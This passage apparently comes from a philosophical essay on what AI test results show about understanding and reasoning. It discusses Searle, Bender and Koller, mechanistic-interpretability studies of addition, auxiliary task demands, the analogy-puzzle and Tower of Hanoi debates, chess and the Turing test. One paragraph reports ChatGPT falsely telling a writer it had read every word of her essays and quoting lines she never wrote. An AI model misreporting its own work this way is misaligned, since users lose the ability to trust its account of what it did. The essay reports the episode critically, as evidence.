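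Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees with Block that his machine isn't intelligent, but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this rather than its internal processing. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that a friend is whispering to him. But the suitor's words would look the same on paper if he had composed them himself, so we have to know how he came up with them. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that an input-output architecture comparable to a brain's is enough for a mind, whatever structure supports it. Anyone who holds a view like this has to address Block's machine.

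A critic who suspects that a real score came from a lookup table can often find out whether that is possible by working out how big the table would have to be. There are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another, and a computer can easily store all the sums. There are nearly 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two twenty-digit numbers, which is far too many to store, so a system that correctly adds twenty-digit numbers picked at random can't be looking up the whole sums.

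### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tried to prove much more than Block did. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese characters to pass back, going only by the shapes of the ones he received. His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does what he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either, and that no other program could make it understand.

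An obvious reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents can say that he would now be carrying out a process that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as none of the cells in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. People who find this absurd tend to accept Searle's argument, and others don't. The story can't settle the disagreement, because it shows only that Searle doesn't understand Chinese.

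Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and allowed that something else with the same causal powers might think too. But he claimed that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he is right, no score, however high, can show that a computer's program gives it understanding. His Chinese room argument doesn't challenge other conclusions drawn from the score, because he assumes from the start that the answers are excellent. If a hospital only wants to know whether a system will answer medical questions correctly, the argument gives it no reason to expect mistakes.

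In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that philosophers should ignore the Chinese room. They contrast some people's reactions to a strange story with billions of real conversations in which, they say, ChatGPT understands what we ask. They add that ChatGPT, unlike the man in the room, can write stories, translate, and analyse data. But Searle's argument is about every program, so the rulebook could contain ChatGPT's, and the man would then produce the same stories, very slowly. The conversations are also weaker evidence than Cappelen and Dever suppose, since ELIZA's users felt understood too. Cappelen and Dever have a better case when they object to how much weight philosophers have put on one reaction to one story, because most of us can't reliably tell what would emerge from billions of simple steps, whether in a rulebook or a brain.

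### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen the things the speakers write about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them in the other's place. She doesn't notice during small talk, but then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

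Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning if it learns only from the form of language, that is, from words without anything they refer to. The octopus in their story is a living animal, and the argument applies however intelligent it is, so the argument doesn't depend on the system being a computer or lacking intelligence. It would not apply to a program that also learned from a camera and a robot arm, although Searle's argument would.

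The bear example is also a prediction about chatbots, and it now looks wrong. A current chatbot will suggest sharpening a stick or, better, backing away. Bender and Koller could answer that the internet has far more text about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever exchange, so the chatbot hasn't needed to learn what a bear is. But then the failure with the bear no longer supports their argument, which has to rely on their definition of meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate.

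Cappelen and Dever say that critics who deny that text can connect a system with the world ignore externalism, a leading family of theories about how words refer to things. According to these theories, we can talk about Aristotle without having met him because our use of his name traces back through other people's use of it to him. A chatbot that learned "Paris" from people who were talking about Paris might refer to the city in the same way. This is a good reply to the critics. Cappelen and Dever also say that we already know from observation that ChatGPT can talk about Paris, so it must meet whatever conditions the right theory sets. They point out that we reason this way about people, but nobody in the dispute denies that people can talk about Paris. Their argument assumes that ChatGPT has the disputed ability in order to dismiss an argument against it, which is the same mistake as dismissing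 a test score by assuming that the system lacks the ability.

Stone and Stojnić avoid this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) by separating the sentence from whatever produced it. If Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is true, and it gets its meaning from the conventions of English, whether or not Claude has intentions or understands anything. An examiner can therefore mark a chatbot's answers right or wrong without settling whether the chatbot means them. For the same reason, a chatbot's meaningful answers aren't evidence that it understands them.

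Many current systems also fit the octopus story less well than those of 2020. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that many of the most powerful systems process images and sound as well as text. Developers train them on people's ratings of their answers too. Grzankowski and colleagues think it plausible that this training teaches a model something about people's states of mind, because it rewards the model for giving people what they prefer, but they offer no direct evidence. Still, anyone who uses the octopus story against a particular system first has to check that the system learned from text alone.

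In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes like this one to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That fits the octopus example well, since two people could agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it has learned meaning.

### Methods unlike ours

Critics sometimes argue that because a system's mechanism can affect what its score shows, a system with a different mechanism from ours can't have the capacity being tested. Block's machine supports the premise, but Block explicitly rejects the conclusion.

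Block asks us to imagine Martians who behave just like people but whose minds turn out to work quite differently. For example, one species might draw conclusions directly from sentences in ordinary language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide on that basis that the Martians weren't intelligent. His lookup machine is unintelligent because it works by finding a line that somebody else wrote. It would be just as unintelligent if we discovered that some people worked the same way.

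Millière and Rathkopf call the second claim mechanistic chauvinism. In their version, the chauvinist sees that a model does as well as people but gets its answers differently, and takes the difference as evidence that its method isn't general. Their example of addition shows what is wrong with this inference. A general procedure for adding counts as addition even if people use a different one, and a model that used such a procedure could be better at addition than we are. To know whether a model's method is general, we need to find out what range of problems it works on, rather than how closely it resembles ours.

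Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thinking may be the only proper standard for language models, since the only undisputed examples of thinking with language are human and models learn from text that people wrote. They agree that we have to start by looking for abilities like ours, because we don't know what else to look for. But they use human abilities to guide the search, without requiring everything we find to match them. As researchers learn how models work, they may have to revise their list of abilities, and could end up with some that have no human equivalent.

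This reply is more convincing for some capacities than for others. Addition is defined by its results, so any general way of getting them is addition. But what we mean by sympathy seems to include how someone arrives at the right words. A critic who says that a model can't be sympathetic because it feels nothing therefore isn't being chauvinistic in the way that someone who denied it could add would be. The critic should still explain why feeling is essential to sympathy, and then stop using tests that measure only the words.

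In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that mechanism matters. Their target is Centaur, a language model further trained on over ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in such experiments well, and its makers present it as a step toward a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues object that a model trained to match people's choices will naturally match them, and that many different mechanisms could produce the same match. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of seeing that a system gives the same answers as people and crediting it with the competence that explains those answers in people.

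Their framework, LAPITHS, requires evidence about structure as well as output. It rates a system on how closely its design follows what we know about human cognition, how general it is, and how well its performance matches people's. They also tested whether Centaur needed its special training to get its results. In one standard experiment, participants make two choices in a row to win rewards. Other language models, given a description of the task but no training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur in some comparisons. Models without the training also matched brain scans to a similar degree. So neither result is good evidence that Centaur in particular has come to work like a person.

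That is a strong argument against treating Centaur as an explanation of human thought, but a much weaker argument that a system lacks a capacity. Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI systems to aeroplanes, which don't explain how birds fly because they fly by a different mechanism. Aeroplanes still fly, so a sceptic who wants to say that a model can't reason, and not just that it doesn't reason as we do, needs a further argument. Da Pelo and colleagues also admit that a complete structural match is out of reach, since the best model of a cat would be the same cat. Anyone who demands similarity must therefore say which similarities matter and why.

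### "It is just predicting the next word"

The most common objection of this kind is that a language model only predicts the next word. This is a nearly accurate description of what the model outputs, but Cappelen and Dever object to the word "only". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting consists of pigment and oil, but it is also a work of art.

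They consider a stronger version, in which the critic says that prediction fully explains everything the model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the critic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, he has assumed that the model doesn't understand, which is what he had to show. But a careful critic can avoid both problems, though he may still be wrong. He can say that the thing to be explained is the text the model produces, which both sides can describe without mentioning understanding, and that prediction explains this text so well that we have no reason to add understanding.

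According to Grzankowski and colleagues, this critic would have to show that accepting his explanation means rejecting the one that mentions the capacity, and that his is the better of the two. The first condition often fails. A scientist can explain why a woman reaches for her umbrella by describing her nerve cells, and most of us don't think this shows that she had no belief about the rain. Some philosophers do think the two explanations compete, but they must then doubt that people have beliefs too. Someone who applies the argument only to machines has to explain why a low-level description replaces the higher-level one for machines but not for people.

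A low-level description of a system does sometimes rule out a higher-level one. Suppose we want to know whether a man is good at chess. Learning that he is just pushing pieces of wood around doesn't help us decide, because good players do that too. But if we learn that a grandmaster is giving him the moves through an earpiece, we can explain his wins without any skill of his own. "It looks up the sum in a table" is like the earpiece explanation, whereas "It predicts the next word" is like the description of pushing wood, because it doesn't say how the model works out which word to predict.

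The way developers train a model makes this clearer. Each time the model predicts a token, they score it with the penalty

−ln p,

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text says "47 + 38 = 85", and 85 is a single token. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the ninety two-digit numbers gets a penalty of ln 90, or about 4.5. A model that gives 85 a probability of 0.99 gets about 0.01. Training changes the model's settings to reduce the penalty, so it favours anything that produces the right answer. A model that has memorised this sum and one that can add will get the same low penalty. They will differ only on sums that weren't in the text. Knowing that a developer trained a model to predict tokens therefore doesn't tell us which of the two we have.

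Keller and Eisenmann compare this with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, and that simple test produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. They also mention a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, so predicting the word "Austin" involved an intermediate step. The tracing method works only for some prompts, and one example doesn't show that the model reasons whenever it appears to.

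The critic will say that his explanation is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides the matter only if the two explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next word" fits any output, right or wrong, so it gives us no reason to expect one result over another. If we say that a model can track people's beliefs, we expect it to pass other tests of the same ability, and we can be wrong. A critic might reply that he also expects something specific, that the model will fail when someone alters a familiar story. But that expectation comes from the idea that the model matches superficial patterns, which is a more specific claim than that it predicts words, and one that researchers can test.

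Grzankowski and colleagues think training data is probably the better explanation for one kind of output, a model's statements about its own feelings. If a model says that it feels lonely, we can explain this by the many people in its training text who wrote about being lonely, without appealing to any feelings in the model. Critics could try to extend this explanation to reasoning, since the text is also full of people explaining how they reasoned. It does work for a model's reports of its reasoning, because a model can copy the sentence "I checked the sum twice" without checking anything. But it doesn't explain correct answers, because a model can't get thousands of new sums right just by copying the way people talk about arithmetic.

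Stone and Stojnić describe a good example of an empty report. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word". It had not opened them, and it quoted lines she had never written. Her discovery undermined ChatGPT's account of itself but didn't show whether it could have judged the essays if she had pasted them in.

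### Looking at how a network adds

Researchers can sometimes examine a mechanism directly, and arithmetic is a good place to try because they know the right answers. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022), who trained a small Transformer to do addition on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two. The 113-hour clock allows 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network saw about 30% of them during training, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

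At first it learned the training sums and got almost all the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After much more training on the same sums, it began to get the others right too. Nanda and colleagues took the network apart to see what had changed. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle, and to combine the angles x and y using formulas from trigonometry such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

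To check that the network used this method, the researchers removed the parts of its calculation that depended on the method. Its accuracy fell to chance, but did not fall when they removed the other parts instead. Without this check, the finding would be open to the same doubt as the probes for belief.

The network adds using cosines, a method no school teaches, so a mechanistic chauvinist would have to say that it can't do clock arithmetic, even though it gets the sums right, including those it has never seen. Someone who says that it just predicts the symbol after the equals sign would have been right both before and after it switched from memorising sums to calculating them, but would have missed the difference. However, the network was tiny and was trained on only one task, so its success doesn't show that chatbots add by a general method.

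In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer, while another calculated that its last digit was 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. The second pathway seems to rely on a small table of memorised single-digit sums. Schoolchildren also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15 and use this in longer sums, so finding such a table inside a model isn't enough to show that it can't add. Researchers would also have to test whether the rest of its method works on sums that the table doesn't contain.

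## Excused failures and unequal test conditions

People in psychology experiments usually get instructions, and often practice questions with feedback. Researchers have often given language models only the test question. If a model then does worse, the difference in preparation may be the reason. But someone defending a model can find some difference in conditions after any failure, so these excuses need checking too.

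### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. A reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys", even though other words separate them. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition treat this kind of nesting as a hallmark of human language.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb. The largest version was almost perfect on sentences without a phrase like "near the cabinet". With such a phrase added, all four versions did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the first and third nouns were plural and the second was singular, as in "The keys that the man near the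 cabinets holds". Guessing would have been right half the time, so something biased the models toward "hold", probably the plural nouns on either side of "man".

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes the earlier experiment that produced the human results. People looked for agreement errors in sentences of this kind. They also found the inner verb difficult but stayed above chance.

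Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). When he put several example sentences before each question, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, did better than the people, even in the hardest conditions. He also went back to the human data and found that people, even after their training, seemed to be near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure.

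Chinchilla is a newer and larger model than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. But GPT-3, which is larger still, had failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples, so size alone is an unlikely explanation. A critic could also say that the examples taught Chinchilla the grammar instead of showing it what to do, but the same objection would apply to the people, who had practised with feedback. In the original comparison, the people read Italian and GPT-2 read English, which is another flaw that adding examples could not fix.

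### Auxiliary factors

An auxiliary factor is a demand or limit, separate from the capacity being tested, that can make a test-taker fail despite having that capacity. A student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper. An animal may fail the mirror test because it doesn't mind having a mark on its face. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows it lacks the capacity. This assumption leads people to underrate models that fail, much as mechanistic chauvinism leads them to underrate models that succeed.

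One auxiliary factor in language models is how much computing they do before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as researchers allow. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks". It received no new information in between, so its initial failure must have been due to too little processing.

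A model's own habits can also lower its score. The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock developed a general method before it lost its memorised answers to the training sums. Until those answers faded, they interfered with the method, so the network's score on new sums understated what it had learned.

### Asking for a judgement or comparing probabilities

The form of a question can also be an auxiliary factor. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compare two ways to test whether a model can tell "Rachelle had bought that chair" from "Rachelle had bought that chairs". A researcher can show the model both sentences and ask which is more grammatical, with 1 or 2 as the answer. The model then has to understand the question and turn its preference into a number. The researcher can instead calculate the probability that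 the model gives to each sentence, without asking a question. A model that has learned the grammar should give the correct sentence a higher probability.

Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models generally scored better when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked the models questions. Models from two of the five families did barely better than chance when asked, so a researcher who relied on questions would have concluded that they knew almost no grammar. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller for larger models. Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they compared choosing an answer from a list with producing one. They see a parallel in babies, who learn to look toward a named object before they learn to say its name.

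Some of the gap between choosing and producing may come from guessing. A model that knows nothing will get some multiple-choice questions right by luck and almost no open ones, which would look like a hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because both methods offer two options. But on that test, the evidence that smaller models' scores drop more is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The evidence that the method affects the score is stronger, and it supports Hu and Levy's (2023) warning in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that failure on prompted grammar questions isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

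Researchers using different tests have reached opposite conclusions about the same sentences. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models were often wrong and said yes too readily. Another group used the same material to make pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities models assigned to each. Models scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of sentence. The exception was clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, where people were near chance too.

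Dentella and colleagues object that nobody can measure such probabilities in a person, and that people judge a sentence by itself instead of ranking it against another. Millière replies that the probabilities still show whether a model is sensitive to a grammatical feature, and that they predict people's judgements well. The objection is a good reason not to say that a model judges grammar as well as a person does, but it gives no reason to think that the model hasn't learned the grammar. For someone who wants a model to proofread letters, the model's explicit judgements matter more than its probabilities.

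### Idealised people and captive apes

Researchers can also overestimate the human performance they compare a model with, an error Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". For the nested sentences, they would be assuming that people match every verb correctly at first sight, though Lampinen's reanalysis suggests that few of the participants could. That standard would make a model look worse than it is, even if the researchers had carefully equalised the instructions.

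Psychologists who compare apes with children have also faced the problem of unequal conditions. In a 2007 study in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. The researchers took this as evidence that people have evolved special social skills.

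But the testers were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children had also grown up in human families, while the apes lived in sanctuaries. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the tests to apes raised by people who communicated with them a great deal. These apes did better than apes with an ordinary captive upbringing, especially on the social tasks. The result suggests that upbringing accounted for some of the difference that Herrmann and colleagues had attributed to species. It doesn't show that apes are the equals of children, because the human-raised apes were few and may have been unusual in other ways.

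### The shuffled alphabet

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". Hofstadter invented puzzles like this to study how people reason by analogy. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West suspected that GPT-3 was reciting familiar sequences. In *Response* (2023) they gave it puzzles based on an alphabet in an invented order. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2 to 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the puzzles to three GPT models and 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse. Across all the alphabets, people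 got 75% of these puzzles right and GPT-4 got 45%. On more complicated puzzles, people also did badly and the gap was smaller. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline in Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that language models fail at problems with shuffled alphabets because they are bad at counting. They argued that anyone solving these problems has to convert letters into positions. To test this explanation, they let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions, and it then did about as well as people.

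It was right to test the excuse, but the test changed more than the model's ability to count. The version of GPT-4 without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first, which could have helped by itself. The code also made the puzzles familiar again. In one shuffled alphabet, "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", which the code converts to 6 7 8 9 changing to 6 7 8 10. Lewis and Mitchell had shuffled the alphabet to see whether the models could reason about an unfamiliar sequence, and the code replaced that sequence with ordinary counting numbers.

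Lewis and Mitchell also deny that the puzzles require counting. In a shuffled alphabet, a solver doesn't need to know that "b" is the sixth letter, only that "f" follows it. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in such an alphabet, it was always right, and it nearly always identified the previous one. It could therefore find adjacent letters but often failed to use this ability in an analogy. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a solver still has to keep track of how many steps to take, which is easier for people because they can look back at the alphabet. That is a plausible obstacle in puzzles that skip letters, but less so when the answer is only one letter away.

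The counting defence doesn't cover another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In a digit matrix, the solver works out the pattern in a three-by-three grid of numbers and fills in a blank. The blank was always at the bottom right in the original test. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, people's accuracy changed from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine of their checks, so the drop wasn't due to a failure to locate it. But replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score, which suggests it wasn't relying on familiar numbers.

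These models date from 2023 and earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately didn't ask them to reason step by step. Their results are evidence about what those models could do when answering immediately, but they don't settle what a reasoning model would do.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so researchers can make the puzzle much longer by adding disks, without changing its rules. A program can check every move.

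The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list all the moves. They did well with a few disks, but at ten disks their accuracy was zero. As the puzzles approached the length at which the models failed, the models began writing fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. Many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

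Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Its objections spread anyway, and some were good.

One objection was that the models ran out of room for their answers. The table assumes that each move takes ten tokens to write. Its last column shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if it had a 99% chance of getting each move right, independently of the other moves.

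| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 had 64,000 tokens, too few to list the moves for 15 disks however well they reasoned. But they also failed at ten disks, where they had enough. The last column suggests another explanation, because even a solver that is equally reliable on every move will appear to collapse once the puzzle is long enough. The column treats mistakes as independent, which real ones aren't, so it shows only that a sudden drop in perfect solutions needn't mean a sudden loss of ability.

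Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote one. This shows that they knew the method, perhaps because it appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out. The two results are consistent, since the Apple researchers had already given models the method and seen them fail.

His best objection concerned another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the researchers counted failures to solve it against the models. Those failures are not evidence about reasoning. But Claude also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

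Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both excuses in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to remove the problem of answer length, but the models still struggled at around eight disks, so output limits did not explain all the errors. The excuse about impossible puzzles held up, because the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs when given only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution.

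Later experiments located the difficulty more precisely. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They used several fresh calls to a language model for each move and chose the move by vote. But they also supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so they deserve the credit for the planning. Their result shows that models can be very reliable at single moves when they don't have to keep track of a long history.

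Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied that history directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and the facts for a long but simple task, keeping a running total. When they put mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes. Reasoning models were much less prone to this, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. So at least some newer models can follow a simple procedure for about as many steps as the ten-disk puzzle needs, although adding to a total is easier than tracking disks on three pegs.

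### When an excuse counts

A defender who blames a model's failure on an obstacle can remove the obstacle and see whether the score rises, just as a critic can remove a suspected shortcut and see whether it falls. The excuse should count only if removing the obstacle restores performance. Until someone has tried this, the claim that a model failed because it ran out of tokens is no better supported than the claim that it passed because it had seen the answers.

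Help given during a test must not supply the ability being tested. A pupil who fails a multiplication test and then passes with a calculator hasn't shown that she can multiply. One way to check is to give the same help to a test-taker that clearly lacks the ability and see whether it passes. A ten-line program with no language model attached can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that passes by running such a program has shown that it can find the right tool. Lampinen's examples are better help because they don't contain the verb the model has to choose.

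If the score stays low, that excuse has failed, but the model may still have the capacity and be failing for another reason. Its defender can propose another factor and test it. She can't keep proposing factors without testing them, because then no failure could count against the model, and she would be reasoning like the critic who dismisses every success. After several plausible excuses have failed, it is reasonable to conclude that the capacity is missing, as psychologists did about chimpanzees and syntax.

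### A fair human baseline

Neither side can say that a model falls short of people without knowing how people perform under similar conditions. The Apple researchers tested no people on the Tower of Hanoi. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who welcomed their paper, admitted that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to be more reliable than that. It is sensible to expect this of a product, but it isn't a reason to say that the models can't reason, unless Marcus would say the same of the people who make mistakes.

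In 2025 Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models and found common shortcomings. They published a checklist and recommended that researchers decide which people the claim is about and recruit a large enough sample of them. They also recommended giving people and models the same questions under comparable conditions, and reporting the methods so that others can judge the comparison.

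The claim that GPT-3 beats people depends partly on which people it is compared with. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the original letter puzzles with people recruited online, who scored higher on the simplest ones than the students in the 2023 study. GPT-3 scored about the same as before. The researchers suggest that the difference between the groups may come from the participants or from the way each group took the test.

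Human scores also depend on effort. Lewis and Mitchell paid their participants, warned them that they would lose the payment if they failed two simple attention checks, and excluded the results of four people who failed. In their test of analogies between stories, they added a dollar for each correct answer. Without such measures, people may score low because they are bored, which can make a model look better by comparison.

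Test conditions can be comparable without being identical. Lewis and Mitchell tried giving the models nearly the same instructions as the people, but a shorter prompt from Hodel and West's study worked better, so they used that. This was fair to the models, and perhaps slightly generous, since nobody tried several sets of instructions on the people and kept the best. Researchers who want to know what a model can do at its best should compare it with people who have had a similar chance to practise. If they want to know how it will do for ordinary users, they should test it with prompts those users write.

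Hodel and West used their human participants' scores only to check that their own puzzles were valid, not as evidence for or against GPT-3's ability to reason. A similar check on the river puzzles would have shown that nobody could solve the ones with six pairs.

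## Replacing a test after it has been passed

A system may pass a test under fair conditions, with no leaked answers and no known shortcut. A critic can still say that it was the wrong test and ask for another. Sometimes she will be right, because the pass can show that the test required less than we thought. But if she asks for a new test after every pass, she never has to concede anything.

Machines have now passed three tests that many people took seriously: chess, the Turing test and the ARC benchmarks, a series of puzzles and games for AI systems. We can compare what people said before and after each test was passed.

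### Chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon observed that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking. He wrote that if a machine played well, we would have to either admit that thinking can be mechanised or "further restrict our concept of thinking".

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter wrote that he didn't expect a program that only played chess ever to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

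IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Kasparov, in February 1996, though it lost the match, and beat him in a second match in May 1997. It couldn't talk about poetry or even play draughts. Hofstadter changed his mind after the first match. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess well without thinking deeply, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

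This looks like the AI effect, which Hofstadter knew well, since his book had made a misquoted version of Tesler's remark famous. Scientific American reports his argument that once machines acquire an ability, we downgrade it to a merely mechanical one so that people can remain special.

One can still defend his revision as a discovery about chess. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, using chips designed for chess, and rated them by criteria that people had tuned. It could do nothing but play chess, so its lack of general intelligence was clear without discounting its chess results. Its victory therefore showed that beating the best player in the world does not require general intelligence.

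The same facts explain why Kasparov's chess could still count as a sign of intelligence. A person can examine only a tiny fraction of the positions a chess computer can, so he needs good judgement about which moves to consider. But chess is a weaker sign of general ability in people than its reputation suggests. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled earlier studies in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill.

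The discovery leaves open whether Deep Blue was thinking. In 1997 the computer scientist Drew McDermott used Hofstadter's comparison to argue the opposite, writing that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had good evidence that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Whether it requires thought depends on whether searching through millions of positions counts as thinking, which no match could settle.

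### The Turing test

In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing predicted in a 1950 paper that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this figure for a pass mark. In a BBC discussion two years later, he guessed that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

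Since Turing never fixed a pass mark, others have chosen their own. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after a third of the judges mistook it for a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) why fooling a judge might show something important. He thought nothing could win the game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He called this the quick-probe assumption, and the driving examiner makes a similar assumption.

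Several critics rejected the Turing test long before any machine came close to passing it. Searle rejected it in 1980 and Block in 1981, for the reasons already described. In 1990 Robert French objected that the test was too hard, because a judge might expose an intelligent machine that hadn't grown up among people by asking how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Levesque proposed the Winograd challenge partly because he thought the Turing test rewarded deception.

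*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran with students and paid online participants. Each judge had five minutes to talk to a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was the human. The researchers told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA as a control.

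| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the young person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the young person | 56% |
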